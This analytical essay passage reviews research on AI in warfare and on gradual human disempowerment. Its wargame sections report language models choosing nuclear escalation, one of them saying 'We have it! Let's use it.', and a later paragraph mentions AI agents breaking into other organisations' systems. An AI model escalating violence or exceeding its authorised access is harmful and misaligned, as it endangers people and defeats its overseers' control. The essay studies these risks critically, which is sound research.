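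Researchers could also check whether each government's budgets and orders changed soon after events in the other country, such as the release of DeepSeek's model or the announcement of Mythos. To rule out coincidence, they would need to compare these changes with the effects of other events, such as new drone tactics in Ukraine. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and a co-author warn of what Charles Glaser calls "suboptimal arming", a build-up that poorly matches the dangers a state actually faces. In the early 1940s, American scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew, but German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, so the Americans had no serious competitor for most of that race.

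Restraint by either government would be the most informative test, but there has been little of it so far. In November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but probably neither wanted to give AI that role anyway. A better test would be for one government to give up something useful, such as a type of autonomous weapon it was ready to deploy, in a way the other could check. If the other government then did the same, both would seem to prefer mutual restraint and to have been racing out of distrust. If the other government instead used the pause to get ahead, the realists' prisoner's dilemma would look like the right model.

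## Does AI make war more likely?

Two governments can compete in arms for decades without fighting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. AI makes war more likely only if it causes more crises or changes what leaders do in them. It might do so by leaving leaders less time to check reports, giving them bad advice that they trust, making them doubt that their nuclear weapons would survive an attack, or making attacks cheaper for weaker states and armed groups. Most security professionals surveyed in 2026 expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely, but researchers have tested only some of the reasons for expecting this.

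### Less time to check

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. President Kennedy had far more time in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He and his advisers debated in secret for almost a week before he announced a naval blockade, and some who had first favoured air strikes changed their minds.

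AI could leave leaders less time to decide. If one army can find and attack targets within minutes, its opponent may not dare to wait an hour for better information. But AI can also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 15 to work out what their sensors show, which leaves leaders 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to five minutes, leaders have 25. They lose this gain if the enemy's weapons become faster too, or if their own officers press for an answer as soon as the computer produces a recommendation. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in a real crisis.

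### Faster targeting in recent wars

Armies have become faster at choosing targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that finds possible targets in images and other data. Using it, 20 people in one army corps matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Ukraine uses programs such as Delta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions.

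Much less is known about how carefully people check the results. American policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but a commander can meet that requirement after thinking for an hour or just glancing at the results. Israel used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search records of suspected fighters and suggest targets. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each suggestion. Kahn and colleagues cite a later *Washington Post* investigation and think that early reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong. They think the way the army used Lavender reflected how much doubt its commanders were willing to accept. If so, more accurate software alone wouldn't protect civilians, because commanders could still choose to accept a high risk of error. Outsiders would need the army's records to settle the dispute.

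Faster targeting can increase the number of mistakes even if people check each target as carefully as before. If software suggests 1,000 targets, 5 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, the army attacks ten wrong targets. If the software suggests 5,000 targets and the rates stay the same, the army attacks 50 wrong ones. A single mistake can cause an international crisis. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. American officials blamed outdated maps, but many people in China didn't believe them.

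The wars in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine all began for reasons other than AI. They are evidence that AI helps armies fight faster, but not that it makes governments more likely to start a war.

### When people trust the computer too much

People can make deadly mistakes by relying too much on a machine, which psychologists call automation bias, or by rejecting its good advice, which they call algorithm aversion. In 2003, the crews of Patriot batteries relied on a faulty system and shot down friendly aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

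*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could usually change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

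People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time after advice from an AI. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it. However, the differences are modest, and few participants knew much about AI. Changing an answer is also sensible when the advice is right, so these rates measure how willing people are to follow an AI, and only indirectly whether they trust it too much.

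Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the public followed wrong advice from the AI an estimated 18 percent of the time and the cadets 8 percent. The cadets were also more willing to change their answer if the adviser was well tested.

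Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training helped, but their study can't show this. The public had answered in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. They also got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, slightly better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets got 77 percent. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, although that can't remove every difference between the groups.

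The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their analysis includes 1,592 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. (702 people had five easier rounds each, and four-ninths of those rounds came with advice, which makes about 1,560.) The 45 percent therefore seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer.

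### Language models in simulated crises

Military advisers may increasingly consult large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of five models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing among 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. All the models tended to build up their countries' armed forces, even when no country had attacked another.

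Nuclear attacks were rare but still frequent enough to be worrying. They made up 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions when the simulation began peacefully, an average of about one attack per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7 percent of its actions, and once generated the explanation, "We have it! Let's use it."

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 security experts with three OpenAI models in a war game. The experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a clash with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, and the models simulated teams of experts doing the same. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine.

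All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon help select targets. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. An army that used these models to predict how a particular foreign leader would behave could therefore be badly misled.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent was not told.

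The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation in its games.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It reached that level in two games, both times because an accident escalated the lower level it had chosen. Gemini chose all-out war once.

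Payne reports that at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 percent of games. The true figure may be lower, because he seems to count every step on his scale from a limited strike upwards as use, and one of the higher steps is only a threat against cities. This problem doesn't affect his finding that the models had eight ways to give ground and never chose any of them. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, its opponent became less aggressive only a quarter of the time.

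Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four matches against other models. With a deadline, it was much more aggressive and won six of eight. A military that tested such a model only in slow-moving scenarios could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

### What the simulations can't show

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game. A nuclear strike used up some of the model's forces but killed nobody. The game treated all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. Human players might also have used nuclear weapons freely under these rules, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

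The instructions also pushed the models towards war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in a scenario where it was told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Another scenario included the statement that "all options must be considered". The games with deadlines generally had more desperate stories too, so the deadlines may not be the only reason GPT-5.2's behaviour changed. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often when Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, to its instructions.

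The simulations of 2024 and 2026 had different rules, so they can't show whether newer models are more dangerous. They do show that a model's restraint may depend on details its users consider unimportant, which is a good reason not to give it authority over weapons. No state is known to have let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it.

### Fear for nuclear forces

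A government that thinks it could lose its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack has reason to use them early. AI could create this fear by helping an enemy find submarines and mobile missile launchers. James Fearon gave good reasons to think a successful disarming strike would remain extremely difficult, but leaders may act on the suspicion that it has become possible. They might keep more weapons on alert, let junior commanders launch them, or plan to fire as soon as a warning arrives. Each measure makes the weapons harder to destroy and an accidental war more likely.

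Governments might also automate part of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more believable if it is backed by an automated system, because people have less control over whether to carry it out. This gives governments a reason to automate the decision, even though doing so is very dangerous. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter in the 1980s, reportedly so that a small crew could order a launch if the country's leaders were dead.

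There is no public evidence that any state has handed nuclear launch decisions to AI, but this is only moderately reassuring because outsiders did not learn about Perimeter until the 1990s. The 2024 pledge by the United States and China is hard to check, since neither would let the other inspect its command system. The fear that AI will destabilise nuclear deterrence therefore rests almost entirely on reasoning and Cold War history.

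### Smaller wars and armed groups

Most writing on AI and war concerns the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that scholars neglect civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. They cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. These wars can spread if great powers support opposite sides.

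Kempkey and colleagues break the risk of great-power war down into the number of smaller conflicts and the chances that great powers become involved, that their involvement escalates, and that they fail to calm things down. In an invented example, 60 conflicts a year with a 10 percent chance of involvement, a 1 percent chance of escalation and a 10 percent chance of failure would lead to 0.006 great-power wars a year, or about one every 170 years. If the chance of failure rises to 20 percent, the risk doubles. A modest decline in crisis management can thus raise the risk as much as doubling the number of conflicts.

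AI might cause such a decline. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could often restrain the forces they supported, and usually had hours to talk to each other. A militia with AI-guided drones may attack before its foreign sponsor knows about it, and the victim may still blame the sponsor. Kempkey and colleagues think AI is somewhat likely to make such wars spread to the great powers. They judge only the direction of the effect, not its size, and they assume that smaller states and armed groups will get access to capable AI.

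Armed groups have found cheap drones useful. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. But Kempkey and colleagues point out that so far human skill has spread, not knowledge of AI. They think advanced AI would also help terrorists plan attacks, although carrying them out would still be hard.

### How AI could steady a crisis

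Better information can prevent wars. Fearon argued in 1995 that because war harms both sides, there is usually a settlement both should prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it if they disagree about who would win. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points, and a war would do each of them damage worth 10 points. The first state thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, so it expects 65 points from a war and won't settle for less. The second thinks the chances are even. It expects 40 points from fighting, so it will give up at most 60, and no deal is possible. If better intelligence persuades both that the first state's chance is 60 percent, any settlement that gives the first state between 50 and 70 points is better for both than war.

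AI could provide such intelligence by searching satellite images for troop movements or checking whether a reported attack happened. In the early 1960s, American satellite photographs similarly helped to disprove the supposed missile gap. Kempkey and colleagues accept that monitoring and new tools for crisis management could limit the dangers they describe.

Satellite images of a rival's missile launchers can reassure a government, but they also show it where to aim. Better monitoring could therefore make an ordinary border dispute safer but a nuclear stand-off more dangerous. Images also can't show how much a leader is willing to risk. And if each side's AI exaggerates its own army's chances, the two governments will be further from a deal.

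### What data would decide

The fear that people will trust AI when they shouldn't has the best experimental evidence, though the experiments involved people looking at aircraft on a screen. Armies could produce much better evidence during exercises by planting known errors among the targets their software suggests and recording how many the officers catch. They could also publish how long reviewers take in real operations and how often they reject a target. If officers caught nearly all the planted errors even when busy, there would be much less reason to worry.

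Wars between great powers are too rare for us to learn much by counting them before and after the arrival of AI. Crisis exercises are a more practical way to test whether faster decisions are dangerous. Researchers could randomly assign teams of officers to get AI advice, a shorter deadline, both or neither, and have language models play the same exercise under the same rules. They would need many more teams than they have used so far. To reliably detect a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share of teams that escalate, they would need about 290 teams with AI and 290 without. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in all, so they could reliably detect only a rise of nearly 40 percentage points or more.

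Researchers could study smaller wars by comparing conflicts in which outside powers supplied AI-guided weapons with similar conflicts in which they didn't, and counting how often the outside powers' own forces clashed. The nuclear danger will be the hardest to measure because governments keep secret how well they can track an enemy's submarines and what their own computers do when a warning arrives.

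## Could people lose influence to AI by degrees?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without a war, an accident or a sudden takeover. The best-known case for it is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main premise, a sociological one, is that institutions serve people partly because they need people.

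### What happens when nobody needs the workers

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets and governments produce much of what people want partly because people control them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Another reason is that these institutions can't run without human work. A hospital that needs nurses has to offer conditions that nurses will accept, and a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will fire. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because some units wouldn't attack the Russian parliament.

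If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions lose one reason to treat people well. People without wages also have less deliberate control over institutions, because they have little to spend. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that stays loyal to its staff may lose customers to one that replaces them with AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential risk because they think people could eventually be unable to secure even what they need to live.

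The argument applies to the state because it depends on people for taxes. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, mostly from people's pay, so the government has a financial interest in a healthy and educated workforce. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have more reason to please them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil money and don't need to tax their citizens much.

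Political scientists disagree about how much harm such income does. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that oil hadn't generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

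Culture also depends on people. Until recently, people wrote and repeated nearly every story and idea, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to lose them and stop spreading. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas among themselves, so such an idea can now keep spreading without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the process would be enough for people to stop it, because losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in another. For example, voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of that profit on lobbying and changing public opinion. The laws these companies obtained would then bring them more profit.

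Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. Few employers need their work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that nobody has seen a democracy in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position. That is true, but it means the theory relies on a situation with no good precedent.

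### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route to disaster, in which smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She calls this "accumulative" risk and contrasts it with "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and household devices are full of security holes. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what has happened. Riots follow, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts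 grow into larger wars.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without a blackout or a collapse, because institutions could work very efficiently but no longer for people. Kasirzadeh describes a society that is in danger because its institutions have stopped working. The remedies differ too, since backup power stations would help in her scenario but wouldn't help a population that its government no longer needs.

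Kasirzadeh's account gives people who study present harms a reason to take existential risk seriously, because discrimination, surveillance and fraud are among the harms that can accumulate into a catastrophe. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread quickly, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent, because connected countries can also send each other vaccines, engineers and spare parts.

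### Jedlička's sociological critique

Sociologists have begun to respond to fears of this kind. *A sociology without humans* (2026), in *Current Sociology*, treats AI as a threat to humanity and calls for sociological reflection on the huge investments in systems with greater agency. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) critiques the two slow scenarios in detail. He thinks they describe a society that slides towards disaster while people look on.

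Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, welcomes the attention both scenarios give to politics and culture. But he considers them technologically deterministic, meaning they assume that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. His main complaint is that in both scenarios each change only makes the next one worse, whereas real societies also react in ways that slow or reverse a change.

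He names several processes that could produce such reactions, starting with how people interpret events. People respond to what they believe AI is doing, as in Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, so workers may blame AI for layoffs that a bad business decision caused. People who share an interpretation can then mobilise, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or autonomy.

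Early decisions can also be hard to reverse. The British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846, and companies had to follow that choice afterwards. Jedlička expects decisions about whether to publish AI models, or what to train them on, to have similarly lasting effects. Countries will make different choices. The European Union's labour protections may soften job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people say about it. Jedlička therefore doubts that one process will disempower everyone.

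His last group of processes is psychological. Children and lonely adults may become attached to AI companions and later defend them. Others may feel that an AI system is restricting their freedom and rebel, a response psychologists call reactance.

The critique is persuasive about conflict, which both scenarios treat too briefly, but it overstates its point about feedback. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes temporary recoveries, and she mentions thresholds beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. Jedlička's history gives their view some support, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Differences between countries aren't always reassuring, since the Chinese government, for example, could restrain AI firmly without giving Chinese citizens any more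 influence.

In a simple model with invented numbers, both sides could be right at different times. Suppose people have lost a share *L* of their influence. Without opposition, the loss grows by 10 percent a year. Opposition would reduce it by 20 percent a year if people still had their full influence, but it weakens in proportion to the influence they lose. The loss then changes by 10 − 20(1 − *L*) percent a year. When people have lost 30 percent of their influence, the loss shrinks by 4 percent a year. When they have lost 60 percent, it grows by 2 percent a year, and the growth speeds up. The turning point is one-half, and a burst of rapid automation could carry a country past it before opponents had organised. The speed of change therefore matters as much as people's willingness to resist.

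### The social singularity

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI starts to improve so fast that it transforms everything. Jedlička argues that expecting this point could transform society before AI reaches it, or even if it never does. He calls this a "social singularity". It occurs when people's responses to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect how companies develop or use AI, or how governments regulate it. He says a protest or a regulatory delay isn't enough.

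A social singularity could prevent the technological one, which would make the forecast of superintelligence self-defeating. Or governments might ignore the warnings and the technology might arrive anyway. A government that suppressed an uprising against AI could strengthen the companies and officials the rebels had opposed. Jedlička doesn't say which outcome is likely, and he accepts that AI might try to take over regardless of what the public does.

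The concept is useful because it separates the effects of machines from the effects of forecasts about them. However, Jedlička doesn't say how large a change has to be to count as a social singularity. Almost any major AI law responds partly to expectations and redirects governance a little, so a supporter could see a social singularity in many of them. He admits that his framework isn't a complete predictive model.

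### Opposition to data centres in 2026

Americans' resistance to data centres is the largest available test of whether people remain passive. On 14 July 2026, New York's governor ordered the first statewide pause on permits for very large data centres (those drawing at least 50 megawatts). The pause can last up to a year and gives the state time to write rules (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but governors and legislators in other states were hesitant to copy New York (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

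The local movement kept growing. When Mooresville in North Carolina adopted a 12-month pause on new data centres in November, 56 other municipalities in the state already had one, according to WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026). In Common Dreams' *Your Town or City Can Be the Next* (2026), the mayor of Lochbuie, a Colorado town that chose a five-year pause, urges other towns to follow. Organisers help spread the idea. Local Progress' guide for local officials, *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), says the construction boom "is not inevitable" and describes it as a corporate power grab. Jedlička expects this kind of shared interpretation to turn complaints into organised action.

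Most complaints about data centres concern water, noise, pollution and electricity bills, but they are partly linked to fears about AI. In an exit poll at the 2026 midterm elections, large majorities opposed having a data centre in their community, and people who thought AI did more harm than good were especially opposed, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Most Republicans were also opposed but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so the issue apparently didn't outweigh their party loyalty.

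Aurora, Colorado, shows both the strength and the limits of this resistance. The city council rejected a pause on new data centres in August and again in October, then voted unanimously for one on 23 November after months of protest. The same evening, the mayor announced that Vantage Data Centers had abandoned a 500-megawatt project that would have been the largest announced in the state. But OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* reports that the pause left land further east open to data centres. Microsoft had also applied to build another data centre hours before the pause took effect.

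Counting local victories against data centres can exaggerate opponents' effect on the national total. Suppose companies plan 100 data centres and towns block 20. If the companies build 15 of those elsewhere in the country, they still build 95, only 5 percent fewer than planned. Researchers would need to follow the blocked projects to learn how many moved.

The pauses are also mostly temporary. Moreno Valley in California adopted one for 45 days while it considers a permanent ban, according to KVCR News' *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026). Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) says courts would almost certainly reject a permanent or absolute ban, although state laws differ and there are few rulings so far. Some local bodies withhold water or, less often, electricity instead. A pause on grid approvals, like the one in Texas, may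 be harder to avoid than a zoning rule, because a developer who moves to the next town is usually still on the same grid.

None of these measures limits how capable an AI system may be, and proposals that would do so have made less progress. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The previous month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, which Congress hasn't passed, that would bar companies from deploying the most advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

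So far, opposition seems to have changed where, when and on what terms companies build data centres, but there is no public evidence that it has made any company give up a more capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026 after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Those pauses are evidence that AI development can be slowed, but not that protest works.

Jedlička was right to expect people to resist. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their theory predicts people will have this kind of influence at this stage, because councils still depend on residents' votes and developers still need local land and water.

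### Evidence that would support each side

Kulveit and colleagues predict that institutions will listen less to people as they need people less. Places that depend on data centres for revenue offer an early test. Loudoun County in Virginia gets a large part of its tax revenue from them, yet in 2025 its elected board ended developers' automatic right to build them in certain zones. A county can apparently depend on AI's infrastructure and still respond to its residents. The theory will look stronger if the most dependent counties become steadily less willing to refuse projects that residents oppose.

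Researchers could also compare national policy with public opinion over several decades. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this in 2014 for 1,779 proposed American policy changes. They found that average citizens' wishes had almost no effect once they accounted for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups. Critics answered that average and rich citizens usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Researchers need a baseline from before AI, because a government that ignores its voters in 2035 may have ignored them in 1995 too. A further decline in voters' influence would be good evidence for gradual disempowerment if it was largest where AI had replaced the most workers.

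Strikes would test the claim about work more directly. In 2023 Hollywood writers stopped work for almost five months and won limits on studios' use of AI, when studios couldn't produce good scripts without them. If strikes began to fail mainly in occupations that AI could take over, while other workers continued to win theirs, that would suggest workers' power comes from employers' need for their labour. The fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI is too small to show this.

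Jedlička's view would gain support if opponents won binding limits on what companies could build, such as a national cap on the computing power for training a model, and if companies couldn't avoid the limits by moving abroad. Lasting differences between countries with similar technology but different labour laws would also support him. If AI displaced large numbers of workers in several countries and no serious opposition followed, he would have been wrong about mobilisation. A few quiet years wouldn't show this, because he allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it.
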